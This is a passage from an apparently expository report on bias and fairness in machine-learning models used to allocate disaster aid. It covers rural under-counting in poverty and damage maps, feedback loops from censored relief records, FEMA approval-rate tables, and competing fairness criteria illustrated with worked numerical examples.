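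The likely reason is that the predicted label adds little information to the wealth prediction, so the correction fails where that prediction is wrong. Suppose a poor village has a paved road and many metal roofs. Because it looks like a town, the model overestimates its wealth and also labels it urban. Mean calibration then raises the village's predicted wealth when it should lower it.

This is less of a limitation in countries with an up-to-date official classification of every place. The methods are riskier where settlements have grown since the last census, or where displaced people have moved after a disaster.

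### What newer poverty maps add

The 2023 study used a fairly simple model, but more recent work has found similar errors. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (2025) reports that an uncorrected satellite model overestimated wealth in poorer regions and underestimated it in richer ones.

In *Beyond Point Predictions*, Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026) trained a much more complex model on images of roughly 70,000 neighbourhoods in 38 African countries. It explained 75% of the variation in wealth, near the top of the range in published work. Yet a range typically had to be 28.7 points wide on a 100-point wealth scale to contain the true value 90% of the time. Around the average, a range that wide runs from households with few durable assets to households with a television and a refrigerator. When the researchers set a poverty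 line at 20 points and used the model's single best estimates, they wrongly placed 20% of poor neighbourhoods above the line.

One proposed solution is to survey only the neighbourhoods where a model's predictions are uncertain. Elsewhere, an agency would give aid directly to neighbourhoods predicted to be poor and withhold it from those predicted not to be. In simulations for 17 countries, this delivered more aid per eligible recipient than surveying everyone, giving to everyone, or using standard prediction ranges. Most of the direct aid went to poorer rural areas, while surveys were common in and around cities and in some rural pockets.

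The method caps the share of poor neighbourhoods that get nothing, but only on average across the whole population. Suppose the cap is 5% and there are 100 poor neighbourhoods, 10 of them remote. The programme could miss five of the 10 remote ones and still stay within the cap. Pettersson and colleagues suggest setting separate limits for important groups, which would require survey data from each group. They also recommend a small, recent survey in every region where an agency uses the model, though remote villages may again be the hardest places to survey after a flood.

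### Phone records and social media

Aiken and colleagues suggested that mobile phone records, social media or crowdsourced maps might help separate rich from poor within rural areas. Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, tested phone records and satellite data in Sri Lanka. They used data from 2012 and 2013 to rank nearly 14,000 of the country's smallest administrative divisions.

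The model that combined satellite indicators with phone records identified 86% of the 25 poorest larger divisions that group these small units, compared with 69% for satellite indicators alone and 67% for phone records alone. The combined model also included additional features from satellite images, so phone records may not account for all of the improvement.

The model ranked rural divisions better than urban ones, with rank correlations of 0.76 and 0.52, but its performance varied greatly by region. In tests on provinces left out of its training data, it found 94% of the poorest quarter of divisions in the wealthy Western Province and only 46% in the Northern Province, which had suffered years of conflict. An agency that looked only at a national average would not see that the model might perform this poorly in a particular disaster area.

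Phone data also have rural gaps. Records are linked to the nearest tower, and because rural towers are further apart, one tower's average may cover several very different villages. People who have no phone or share one are poorly represented, and their neighbours' calls do not make up for it. The asset-based wealth measure was also imperfect, matching only 17 of the 25 divisions that a separate measure of consumption identified as poorest.

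A disaster makes these gaps worse. If a flood cuts the power to a mobile phone tower, a badly hit village may produce no calls or social media posts, and a model that treats messages as a sign of distress would rank it below a town with working phones. A lack of messages can be useful evidence if the developer knows which towers have failed, but the number of posts alone is a poor measure of need. Social media data also overrepresents people with smartphones and a connection, who can most easily apply for aid online.

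### Damage maps and scattered buildings

A poverty map can't show which homes a storm has destroyed. To identify them, agencies use models that compare images from before and after the disaster, or classify the later images. These models don't rely on aid applications, but several of their known weaknesses could affect how they assess rural buildings.

The system may have no record of a building. Damage maps generally report on buildings from an earlier inventory, as *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) explains, so a house missing from the inventory can't appear as damaged. Inness (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, shows how such omissions can begin in the training data. In images from Pointe-Noire in the Republic of the Congo, the people who outlined buildings for a mapping project had missed some near trees.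 Training penalizes a model for detecting an unlabeled building, so with enough such examples the model learns to ignore similar buildings elsewhere.

Overall accuracy can hide a high error rate in rural areas. Suppose a storm damages 900 town buildings and 100 village huts, and the model misses 5% of the town buildings and half of the huts. It misses 95 of the 1,000 damaged buildings, or 9.5%, which seems acceptable unless someone checks the villages separately.

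Image resolution is another obstacle. The free images from Europe's Sentinel satellites have pixels 10 metres across, so a house measuring 6 by 8 metres fills less than half of one. *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response* (2025) reports good results for floods, wildfires and tsunamis, which change large continuous areas. But the model detected no damage from an earthquake in Mexico, where the affected buildings were small and far apart within a densely built-up area. Scattered farmhouses in rural regions would present the same difficulty.

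Models may also base their prediction for a building partly on its surroundings. *Neighbourhood shortcuts* tests nine damage models for this. Using the surroundings could help in a flattened town, where most of the neighbouring buildings are damaged, but it could cause a model to miss a single collapsed house among intact ones.

Clouds and rubble can also keep damaged buildings out of the data. After earthquakes on the Venezuelan coast in June 2026, a system called HASTE mapped about 72,000 buildings. Clouds hid 3,000 of them, and the system flagged 8,400 of the rest, about 12%, as damaged (*HASTE*, 2026). At that rate, about 365 of the hidden buildings would also be damaged. HASTE correctly marks hidden buildings as unknown, but an agency that counted only confirmed damage would treat them as intact. The system can also miss a damaged building when the rubble falls outside the building's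 original outline.

Little is known about how often these problems lead to rural under-counting. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* lists only two formally documented uses of satellite building-damage models during real disasters, the 2023 earthquake in Turkey and a tornado outbreak that struck Rolling Fork, a small town in Mississippi, although it describes others as likely. To measure a rural gap, analysts would need ground surveys of damaged buildings in both villages and towns after the same disaster, including buildings missing from the map.

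## How one allocation shapes the data for the next

Each disaster adds new payments, applications and damage surveys to the data used for the next allocation. If a model helped decide who got aid, those records partly reflect its earlier allocations, and training its next version on them creates a feedback loop. A rural shortfall can stay the same size through such a loop, or it can grow. Growth requires further conditions, and most research on feedback loops that widen disparities concerns policing.

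### Records that stop at the amount supplied

Relief records are often *censored*, which means that they show only the need that an agency served. If a district receives supply *v* and its true need is *c*, the record shows the smaller of the two:

recorded need = min(*v*, *c*)

If a village needs 100 food parcels and the agency sends 40, the distribution list shows 40. If the agency sends 130, the list shows 100 and 30 parcels are left over, so only the larger delivery reveals the true need. An agency that keeps track of leftovers can at least tell that a village with no parcels left over from a delivery of 40 needed 40 or more. A developer who trains a model on the figure of 40 treats this minimum as the village's actual need.

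Damage surveys can have a similar ceiling. In *Tracking Disaster Losses*, a FEMA presentation, Zohn (2016) warns that preliminary damage assessments may be thorough only until a state reaches the minimum for a disaster declaration. If the minimum is $10 million and surveyors ease off once they reach it, floods that did $12 million and $60 million of damage could both be recorded at about $10 million.

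### Two districts with equal need

Suppose an urban and a rural district each need 100 units of aid after every flood, and the agency has 120. It first gives the urban district 80 and the rural district 40, perhaps because the rural roads are bad. Both districts use everything they get, so the record shows 80 and 40. If the agency divides its next 120 units in proportion to the record, the split is 80 and 40 again. The split stays the same each time the agency repeats this, even if someone repairs the roads, because the record never includes the 60 units of unmet rural need.

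In this case the gap persists but does not grow. It would grow if the agency sent any spare aid to the district with the larger record. With a budget of 130, the split would become 90 and 40, and with 140 it would become 100 and 40.

A large budget can partly correct the record. In the table, the agency always divides aid in proportion to the previous round's record, but it has 240 units in the second and fourth rounds.

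| Round | Budget | Urban aid | Rural aid | Urban record | Rural record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 80 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| 2 | 240 | 160 | 80 | 100 | 80 |
| 3 | 120 | 67 | 53 | 67 | 53 |
| 4 | 240 | 133 | 107 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

In the second round, the urban district receives more than it can use, so its record stops at 100 while the rural record rises to 80. The next split is then about 67 and 53. After a second generous round, the records show the full need of both districts, and the split becomes equal.

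This works only if the budget is large. Starting from the 80–40 split, the urban district receives more than 100 units only if the budget exceeds 150, and any smaller budget leaves the proportions unchanged. Relief budgets are often far below that level relative to need, as in north-eastern Bangladesh after the 2022 floods.

### A runaway loop in policing

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies programs that use crime records to decide where to send officers. Officers can discover crime only where they go, and the programs then train on what the officers find.

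The researchers represent this with an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. Each day, the colour of a ball drawn at random determines which neighbourhood the only officer visits. The ball then returns to the urn, and if the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in. The share of red balls is the program's current estimate of the red neighbourhood's share of crime.

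If the two neighbourhoods have equal crime rates, the share of red balls settles at a random value whose probability distribution depends only on how many balls of each colour there were at the start. With two red balls and one black at the start, the red neighbourhood gets two-thirds of the patrols on average, and more than half of them in three out of four runs. More data does not correct the early imbalance, because that imbalance determines where the data comes from.

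A small difference in crime rates can have a much larger effect on patrols. Suppose an officer finds crime on 10% of visits to the red neighbourhood and 11% of visits to the black one. Patrols in proportion to crime would give the red neighbourhood about 48% of visits, but in the long run it gets none. Each visit to the black neighbourhood is slightly more likely to add a ball, and the extra balls lead to more visits, which add still more balls.

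Ensign and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with data from Oakland, California. One neighbourhood had 609 recorded incidents and another had 7, although estimated drug use was much closer, at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day. Allocating officers in proportion to estimated drug use would have put 61% of them in the first neighbourhood. When the urn model used only crimes that officers discovered, it eventually assigned every officer there.

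A gap between two districts' records grows less automatically in disaster relief than in policing. A patrol finds more crime where there is more to find, so that neighbourhood's record grows faster. But when two districts both use up all the aid they receive, each unit of aid adds one unit to the record in either district. Censoring alone, which limits recorded need to the amount of aid supplied, therefore preserves the gap. The gap grows only if the agency also favours districts with larger records, for example by funding only those at the top of a ranking.

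### Reports from outside the loop

The policing loop weakens if the program also uses crimes that residents report, because residents can call the police whether or not an officer is nearby. In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, if reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, the researchers' formula gives the red neighbourhood 46% of patrols, close to the correct 48%. If reports have 5% of the weight, the neighbourhood gets 29%.

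These figures assume that residents of both neighbourhoods are equally likely to report crime. Suppose instead that crime rates are equal but residents of the red neighbourhood report half as often. With equal weights, the same formula gives the red neighbourhood only a third of the patrols, which matches its share of the reports. The officers' discoveries are accurate, but they cannot correct the split because they depend on where the officers go. In disaster relief, applications and calls for help would play a similar role to crime reports, and a village without a phone signal may send few of either.

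Ensign and colleagues propose discounting discovered crimes according to how often officers visit. If 90% of patrols go to one neighbourhood, the program ignores 90% of the crimes officers discover there. In simulations, this brought the urn model close to the true crime rates. It also improved the results of PredPol, a commercial policing program, although they remained noisy. However, the method would not recover censored need, because a rural district that uses all of its 40 units has a usage rate of 100% whether it needed 50 units or 500.

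### Learning a fair split from censored data

In *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems*, Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues (2018) deal directly with records of the form min(*v*, *c*). They mention disaster aid as a possible use, but their main example is also policing. In their model, an allocator repeatedly divides a fixed supply among groups and sees only how many people it served in each. The aim is to serve as many people as possible while giving people in need nearly the same chance of help whichever group they belong to.

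They prove that no algorithm can guarantee this for every possible pattern of need unless it repeatedly sends each group enough for at least half its members. For example, a flood might usually leave a few dozen of a village's 1,000 households in need, while a severe flood could leave 499 or all 1,000 in need. An agency that never sends more than 400 parcels would run out in both severe cases, so its records would look the same. It could find out by sending most of its supply to each village in turn, but the other villages would go short in the meantime. Even this would not be enough if the agency's total supply covered less than half of the largest group.

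The result applies only to very strict standards of fairness. If the largest group has 1,000 members, the result holds only when the permitted difference in people's chances of aid is below 0.05 percentage points. The proof also relies on patterns of need chosen to be as hard to learn as possible, and the patterns after real floods may be easier to learn.

The problem is manageable if the allocator knows the shape of the distribution of need. Elzayn and colleagues use the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events, in which the average is the only unknown. Suppose an agency sends 35 parcels to a village in every round. If average need is 40, the village has parcels left over about a fifth of the time. If average need is 60, it almost never does. The agency can therefore estimate average need from how often parcels are left over, even though most rounds are censored.

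Elzayn and colleagues' algorithm starts with an equal split. After each round, it estimates every group's average need, allowing for the censoring, and calculates the best fair split for those estimates. Computer scientists call such an algorithm *greedy* because it acts on its current estimates and doesn't allocate anything just to gather information. The one exception is when the calculation gives a group nothing. The algorithm then repeats its previous split, because a group that receives nothing produces no data. Elzayn and colleagues prove that the algorithm eventually reaches the best fair split if need follows the assumed distribution.

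They tested it on crimes reported in 21 Philadelphia police districts between 2006 and 2016. The Poisson distribution fitted the daily counts well, even though district averages ranged from about 11 crimes to 44. The city averaged 564 reported crimes a day, more than the number of officers in any of the learning tests, so some censoring was unavoidable.

With 500 officers, the split settled close to the best fair one well before the end of 2,000 simulated days. The algorithm still underestimated crime in every district, but its estimates correlated at 0.9975 with the correct ones, so their relative sizes were nearly right. With fewer officers, censoring was more frequent and the results were worse.

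Two thousand rounds take about five and a half years if they are daily, but 2,000 years in a district that floods once a year. The Poisson distribution is a doubtful model for floods, which damage neighbouring homes together and leave some years with no need at all. Elzayn and colleagues also assume that past allocations don't affect later need, but a family that never got help to repair its roof may need more help after the next storm.

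### Sending more in order to learn

*Learning to Allocate Resources with Censored Feedback* (Montanari, Fiegel and colleagues, 2026) considers a harder case in which the cause of a failure is unclear. In its model, spending on an option succeeds only if there is demand for it in that round and the amount exceeds an unknown minimum. For example, an agency might give a village $5,000 to reopen its clinic, only for the clinic to stay closed. The repairs may have cost $8,000, or the clinic may have had no staff, in which case a larger repair grant would not have helped.

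For any algorithm that must learn which of *K* options works best over *T* rounds, there is provably some situation in which it achieves, on average, at least √(*KT*)/32 fewer successes than an allocator with perfect information. With 10 districts and 1,000 rounds, this minimum is about three successes, but the actual loss may be much higher.

Montanari and colleagues' algorithm occasionally gives one option a deliberately large share of the budget to get a more informative result. Its main guarantee holds only if the ideal allocation gives every option at least a known minimum. They tested the algorithm in simulations based on education and advertising data, where a poor allocation means a wrong answer or a lost sale, but in disaster relief a poor allocation could leave another village without food.

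### FEMA's table of approval rates

A feedback loop can also form without machine learning. FEMA's 2019 guidance gave states a table of how often past requests for household aid had succeeded at different cost-to-capacity ratios. The table's figures were outdated, as GAO found higher recent approval rates in every range.

| Cost-to-capacity ratio | Approved, 2008–2016 | Approved, 2020–2023 |
|---|---|---|
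| Above 25 | 85% | 91% |
| 10 to 25 | 45% | 78% |
| Below 10 | 10% | 25% |

A localised rural disaster in a large state can easily fall into the lowest range. The refused requests in NBC News's count had an average cost of $3.3 million, and a disaster of that cost has a ratio below 10 in any state with more than $330 billion in taxable resources.

FEMA's *Individual Assistance Declarations Factors Guidance* describes the table as a historical reference to help states plan, including for the damage they should expect to handle without federal aid. GAO found that states used the table to judge their chances of approval and that FEMA's regional offices included it in training materials. Officials in four states said refusal letters gave no specific reasons, so states had little feedback on their own requests.

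A state that sees a 10% chance of success may decide a request isn't worth the staff time. Its residents then get no household aid from FEMA, and the next table doesn't include their disaster. *Visibility Allocation Systems* (2025) calls this kind of effect *performativity*, meaning that predictions influence the people whose decisions create the data.

This loop would not necessarily lower the approval rates in the table. Suppose 20 small disasters lead to 20 requests and two approvals, a rate of 10%. If states drop ten requests that would have failed anyway, the rate rises to 20% with the same two approvals. This could explain some of the increase from 10% to 25%. The loop does harm when states drop requests that would have succeeded, and approval rates cannot show how many of those there were.

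There is little direct evidence that the table discouraged states from requesting aid. Officials in two states expect a refusal and don't ask for household aid, but GAO does not report whether the table was the reason. The total number of requests also rose by nearly a quarter between fiscal years 2015 to 2018 and 2020 to 2023, the two periods GAO compared. The table may still have discouraged requests for small disasters, since the total does not separate them from large ones.

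FEMA has since replaced the old figures. According to GAO's update on its recommendation, by February 2026 the agency had published data for 2008 to 2025 and planned to update them every year. An average over all 18 years would still be slow to reflect changes in policy. Past rates may now overstate some states' chances of approval because of the partisan gap in refusals, which ABC News' *Trump is taking longer to approve disaster aid, denying Democratic states more* (2026) also reports.

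### Would a model create such a loop in disaster relief?

Unlike police patrols, which return to the same neighbourhoods every day, floods often strike different places. *Coordinating Disaster Emergency Response with Heuristic Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argues that every disaster is unique, so it makes no sense to model one with data from others. An agency following this advice would avoid a feedback loop between disasters, but it would have almost no data in the first hours of a new one. The argument is less convincing for the haor, where floods return every year.

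A model that relies on general features can also carry a shortfall to new places. The urn model keeps a separate count for each neighbourhood, so its errors stay where they began. But the formula for the four villages subtracts five points for every kilometre from town, so it would also lower the score of a remote village that had never flooded before.

Independent measurements of need offer better protection. In health aid, for example, *Causal Machine Learning for Cost-Effective Allocation of Development Aid* (2024) describes a model that predicts new HIV infections instead of past payments. Using data from 2017, the model recommended more money for countries such as India and Brazil, which had many new infections but had not previously received much aid.

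After a flood, household surveys and satellite images could serve the same purpose if they cover remote places well. Official damage assessments are easier to obtain, and FEMA has posted reports on them since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Preliminary Damage Assessments for Major Disasters*. These assessments measure damage before FEMA pays any aid, but Zohn warns that they may miss losses above the declaration minimum.

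Even accurate damage records can create a feedback loop when they guide prevention spending, though this loop may favour places that previously received less protection. *Censored Semi-Bandits* (Verma, Rajkumar and colleagues, 2019) models patrols that deter crime, so a well-patrolled street has few recorded crimes. Similarly, a town with a good flood wall may have no recorded damage. A model trained on damage records would then favour unprotected villages, which could reduce their shortfall but might also cut funding for the wall's maintenance.

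Developers are also likely to retrain a relief model much less often than a policing program. In the PredPol simulations, the program retrained every day on the previous 180 days of data. A relief agency might retrain its model after each major flood, perhaps a few times a decade, and its budget and rules could change in between. This makes runaway growth less likely, but a past shortfall can still persist, because a model can carry it over from its first training and infrequent retraining leaves the error in place for longer.

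No one appears to have measured such a loop in disaster relief. The research on censored allocation relies on mathematical proofs and on simulations, many using data from policing, education or advertising. Researchers could test for the loop directly by following one programme through at least two disasters and surveying need independently after each. They could then compare the change in the rural shortfall with the change in similar areas where officials allocated aid without the model.

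## Fairness criteria for dividing scarce aid

Even with accurate data on how many households in each district need help, an agency that can't afford to help them all must still decide how to divide the aid fairly. Researchers have proposed several criteria, and the same budget can produce very different allocations depending on which one the agency adopts.

### Two districts and 1,500 grants

Suppose a flood hits an urban district of 10,000 households and a rural district of 5,000. To make their homes habitable, 1,000 urban households and 2,000 rural households need help. An aid agency has 1,500 grants of equal size. One grant restores an urban home, but a rural home takes 1.5 because repairs cost more there. The agency gives every household it helps enough to finish the repairs.

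| Rule | Urban grants | Rural grants | Urban homes restored | Rural homes restored | Total restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 333 | 1,333 |
| Equal grants per household in need | 500 | 1,000 | 500 | 667 | 1,167 |
| Equal shares restored | 375 | 1,125 | 375 | 750 | 1,125 |
| Greatest number restored | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 333 | 1,333 |

The top and bottom rows match only because statistical parity happens to give the urban district as many grants as it has households in need. If only 500 urban households needed help, the district would still get 1,000 grants under statistical parity, and half would be surplus.

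### Statistical parity

Statistical parity means that groups receive aid at the same rate, whatever their need:

average aid per household (urban) = average aid per household (rural)

Under statistical parity, 1,500 grants for 15,000 households means that each district gets one grant for every ten households. The moral idea is that group membership should not affect what people receive. This criterion is attractive when the measure of need is suspect, for example because surveyors missed many rural losses. But when need really differs between districts, it can be badly unfair. In the example, the rural district has two-thirds of the households in need but gets one-third of the grants.

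The "four-fifths rule" in American employment law has the same weakness. It requires an employer's selection rate for any group to be at least 80% of the rate for the most-selected group, and *Fair Regression* (Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, 2019) cites it as an application of statistical parity. If a relief agency gave the same number of grants per household in need, the urban district would get 5 grants per 100 households and the rural district 20. The urban rate would be a quarter of the rural rate, so the agency would fail a four-fifths test because it allocated grants according to need.

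Some models predict an amount instead of making a yes-or-no decision, such as Yesmin and Akter's proposed model of flood damage in dollars. For these, an analyst can compare average predictions, as in *Fair Regression under Sample Selection Bias* (2021):

mean difference = average prediction (group 0) − average prediction (group 1)

A mean difference of zero does not guarantee equal rates of aid. Suppose a model predicts damage of $50,000 for every rural village, $20,000 for half of the urban neighbourhoods and $80,000 for the other half. The averages are equal, but if the agency helps places above $60,000, no village gets anything. Agarwal and colleagues therefore use a stricter definition, in which the same share of each group must lie above every possible cut-off *z*:

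P(prediction ≥ *z* | group) = P(prediction ≥ *z*)

Here P is a probability and the vertical bar means "given". A model that meets this condition produces equal rates of aid wherever the agency sets its cut-off.

### Parity conditional on vulnerability

An agency can satisfy statistical parity while helping the wrong people within each group. Jo, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems*, discuss this problem in homeless services in Los Angeles, where applicants receive a vulnerability score from 0 to 17. The city could house equal shares of each racial group and still choose the least vulnerable members of each. The researchers therefore define parity among people with the same score *ℓ*:

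P(aid | urban, score = *ℓ*) = P(aid | rural, score = *ℓ*)

The moral idea is to treat like cases alike. In the flood example, suppose 300 of the urban households in need and 800 of the rural ones have no savings or insurance. Restoring all their homes takes 300 urban grants and 1,200 rural grants, which uses the whole budget. Equally vulnerable households are treated the same in both districts, although the rural district gets four times as many grants.

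Giving a village and a town neighbourhood with equal scores the same chance of aid is fair only if a score means the same thing in both places. If the score relies on a satellite model that overestimates rural wealth, the village is likely to be poorer than the neighbourhood, so giving both the same chance under-serves the village.

### Equal chance given need

Elzayn and colleagues designed their learning algorithm for censored records around equal chance given need. If a group has *c* people in need and the agency serves *s* of them, the group's chance of aid is

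*f* = expected value of (*s* ÷ *c*)

An allocation is fair if *f* differs by at most *α* between any two groups. Setting *α* to 0 requires exact equality, and setting it to 1 allows any allocation. The idea comes from equality of opportunity, the principle that two households with the same need should have the same chance of receiving aid wherever they live. Elzayn and colleagues call their definition minimal because it does not restrict how an agency treats people who are not in need.

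The agency also has to decide what counts as serving someone. If it counts grants, equality means 500 urban and 1,000 rural grants, or one for every two households in need, which restores half of the urban homes but only a third of the rural ones. If it counts restored homes, equality means 375 urban and 1,125 rural grants, which restore 37.5% of the homes in each district. Restored homes are the better measure of need met, because a rural household can't recover with one grant.

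An agency that measures service over several floods must also choose how to average. *Fairness and Utilization in Allocating Resources with Uncertain Demand* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2019) divides the expected number of people served by the expected number in need. Suppose an agency sends a village 100 food parcels after every flood. Half of the floods leave 100 people in need and the other half leave 900. Averaging the share served in each flood, as Elzayn and colleagues do, gives about 56%, the midpoint of 100% and 11%. Donahue and Kleinberg's measure gives 20%, because over one flood of each kind only 200 of 1,000 people in need get a parcel. Their measure seems more suitable for relief, because it gives each person equal weight and most people in need are in the severe floods.

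Both measures assume that the agency can identify who needs help within a district. Elzayn and colleagues also consider an agency that hands out aid at random within each district. A person's chance of aid then depends only on the number of grants per resident, so equal chance given need is the same as statistical parity. The two districts would get 1,000 and 500 grants, and on average only 300 of the 1,500 would go to households in need.

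### Equal prediction error

An agency may also want its model to be equally accurate for every group. One version compares average squared errors:

average of (true need − predicted need)², urban = average of (true need − predicted need)², rural

Mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the errors regardless of sign, works the same way. The moral idea is that no group should bear more of the model's mistakes than another.

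Errors of the same size can shift aid in opposite directions. Suppose the model predicts that 1,200 urban and 1,800 rural households need aid, when the true figures are 1,000 and 2,000. It is wrong by 200 in both districts, but if the agency divides 1,500 grants in proportion to these predictions, the urban district gets 600 instead of 500 and the rural district gets 900 instead of 1,000. An audit of predictions should therefore report the average *signed* error in each group, which shows whether the model tends to overestimate or underestimate need.

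Equal error can also make a model worse without helping anyone. If rural need is harder to predict, the developer could equalise the errors by making urban predictions less accurate. Agarwal and colleagues propose a limit called bounded group loss instead, which keeps the average error in every group below a chosen level *ζ*:

average error (group) ≤ *ζ*, for every group

If rural errors are too large, the developer has to collect more rural data or find more informative features. For relief, this seems more useful than requiring equal error, as long as the developer also checks whether the model overestimates or underestimates need.

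### Equal outcomes

The purpose of aid is to help people recover, so an agency could compare how many people in each group end up well. Jo and colleagues write this as

P(good outcome | urban) = P(good outcome | rural)

A good outcome might be living in a safe home a year after the flood. The calculation includes people who never needed aid, so a group that suffered less damage would have a higher rate of good outcomes even without aid.

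In the flood example, 90% of urban households and 60% of rural ones have habitable homes before any aid arrives. Spending all 1,500 grants in the rural district would restore 1,000 homes and raise the rural share to 80%, still below the urban share. Equalizing the shares would take at least 2,250 grants, all spent in the rural district. Both districts would then be at 90%, and 1,000 urban families would still have uninhabitable homes and no aid.

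Those families could reasonably object that their neighbours' intact homes do not help them. The case for equal outcomes is stronger when a gap results from earlier discrimination that the agency wants to repair. Jo and colleagues cite a 2018 report from Los Angeles in which Black people received housing at about the same rate as white people but returned to homelessness more often than any other group.

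### Priority to the worst off

Another approach is to improve the position of whoever is doing worst. Relief planners often trace this to the philosopher John Rawls, and *Revisiting Gini for equitable humanitarian logistics* (2021) describes it as one of the oldest and most popular approaches to fairness. Applied to districts, the rule is to

maximise the smaller of (share of urban need met, share of rural need met)

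In the example, this gives 375 urban and 1,125 rural grants, the same split as equal shares restored. Any other split would leave one district with less than 37.5% of its need met.

The effect of a rule that gives priority to the worst-off depends on whether the agency compares districts or households. If it ranks households by hardship, the poorest ones come first wherever they live. If it compares only districts, it could raise the rural share by repairing the homes of the best-off rural families. Even when the worst-off people are very expensive to help, the rule puts any improvement for them ahead of much larger gains for others.

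### Greatest total benefit and the cost of waiting

A utilitarian agency would maximise the total benefit of its aid. If every restored home counts equally, it would

maximise (urban homes restored + rural homes restored)

The agency would serve the whole urban district before spending anything in the rural one, because a grant restores one urban home but only two-thirds of a rural one. Power companies follow a similar order. Government Technology describes how they first reconnect the major lines that serve large areas, so the last house on a single remote line may wait much longer.

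The number of people served is a crude measure of benefit, because a family that has gone a week without clean water needs it more urgently than a family that ran out this morning. Holguín-Veras, Pérez and colleagues (2013), in *On the Appropriate Objective Function for Post-Disaster Humanitarian Logistics Models*, address this with *deprivation cost*, the economic value of the suffering that people experience when they lack a good or service. They propose that relief planners minimise

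social cost = logistics cost + deprivation cost

*Inventory-Allocation Distribution Models for Postdisaster Humanitarian Logistics* (Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras, 2016) turns this idea into a detailed model of deliveries, in which deprivation cost increases faster the longer people wait. Suppose the cost per person in dollars is the square of the number of days without food. One more day raises it from $1 to $4 in a town that has waited one day, and from $16 to $25 in a village that has waited four. The extra day therefore does three times as much harm per person in the village.

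Using deprivation cost protects remote places better than some simpler methods do. Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras point out that a planning model with a fixed penalty for each missed delivery may skip distant places because the penalty is smaller than the cost of the trip. With deprivation cost, the penalty keeps growing until the trip is worthwhile. But their model assumes that everyone has the same needs and that a delivery completely undoes the harm of waiting, which is untrue of a child who has gone hungry for days.

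Minimising total deprivation cost can still be very unfair to remote places. Gutjahr and Fischer (2018), in *Equity and deprivation costs in humanitarian logistics*, prove that with a fixed budget there is no limit to how unfair the result can be. For example, suppose an agency has $300 a day for transport, and a delivery costs $100 to a nearby village and $400 to a remote one of the same size.

| Plan | Days between deliveries, nearby | Days between deliveries, remote | Deprivation cost per day, for one person in each village |
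|---|---|---|---|
| Equal waits | 1.67 | 1.67 | $3.33 |
| Lowest total cost | 1 | 2 | $3.00 |

Both plans use the whole transport budget, but under the one with the lower total, the remote village waits twice as long as the other village. In this example, the ratio of that plan's waits is the square root of the ratio of delivery costs, so a village that cost 100 times as much to reach would wait ten times as long.

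Gutjahr and Fischer address this by adding a penalty for inequality, based on the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone is equal and approaches 1 when one person has everything. Using data from Nepal's 2015 earthquake, they found that accepting slightly higher average deprivation could greatly reduce inequality. Another option, in the dissertation *Dynamics of Deprivation Cost in Last Mile Distribution*, is to minimise the *largest* deprivation cost. In the example, both villages would then get a delivery every 1.67 days.

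Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras object to making fairness a fixed requirement in a model. If every village must get a set minimum and supplies run short, no plan satisfies the rule, and the modellers have to keep changing it until one does. This is a good objection to fixed minimums, but it doesn't apply to equal shares, because an agency can lower the share to fit its supplies.

### The price of fairness

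Equal shares restored and the greatest number restored differ by 208 homes in the flood example. Researchers express such a difference as the *price of fairness*. Donahue and Kleinberg define it as

price of fairness = most people served without a fairness rule ÷ most people served under the rule

A price of 1 means that fairness costs nothing. Here it is 1,333 ÷ 1,125, or about 1.19.

The agency could also choose something in between. If it restores a share of urban homes that is *α* higher than the share of rural homes, it can restore 1,125 + 250*α* homes in total. A gap of 10 percentage points allows 25 more families to go home. Restoring the full 1,333 homes requires a gap of 83 points, with every urban home restored but only one in six rural homes.

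In this example, dividing aid fairly reduces its total benefit because rural repairs cost more. In Donahue and Kleinberg's model, a unit of aid serves one person anywhere, and fairness can reduce the total benefit because the agency must place its supplies before it knows where people will need them. They give an example of two coastal villages that share two generators. Each generator can power one house after a storm. In any week, village A has a 40% chance of losing power in two houses, and village B has a 70% chance of losing it in three.

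| Generators in A and B | Expected houses powered | Chance for a house in need, A | Chance for a house in need, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 1.4 | 0% | 67% |
| 1 and 1 | 1.1 | 50% | 33% |
| 2 and 0 | 0.8 | 100% | 0% |

Placing both generators in B powers the most houses, an expected 1.4, but leaves A with no chance of help. Placing one in each village reduces the gap to 17 points but lowers the expected number to 1.1, so the first plan powers about 1.27 times as many houses. A weekly lottery would give both villages equal chances and power more houses than the fixed one-each plan. If the committee placed one generator in each village 80% of the time and both in B the other 20%, a house in need would have a 40% chance in either village, and the expected number of houses powered would be 1.16.

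Donahue and Kleinberg prove that if an agency can divide aid into fractions or use such lotteries, the price of fairness is never more than 1 ÷ *α*. If *α* is 10%, for example, the agency can start with the plan that serves the most people and cut every group served at a higher rate to exactly 10%. The rates then differ by at most 10 points, and each group keeps at least a tenth of its original service, so the price of fairness can't exceed 10. This guarantee is weak, since the agency might still serve 90% fewer people. If the rates must be exactly equal, the price of fairness has no upper limit.

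When need in every district follows the same distribution, scaled to that district's average, the plan that serves the most people is already fair, so the price of fairness is exactly 1. Exponentially distributed need is one example. But the proof requires some need in every period, so it doesn't cover places that flood only in some years.

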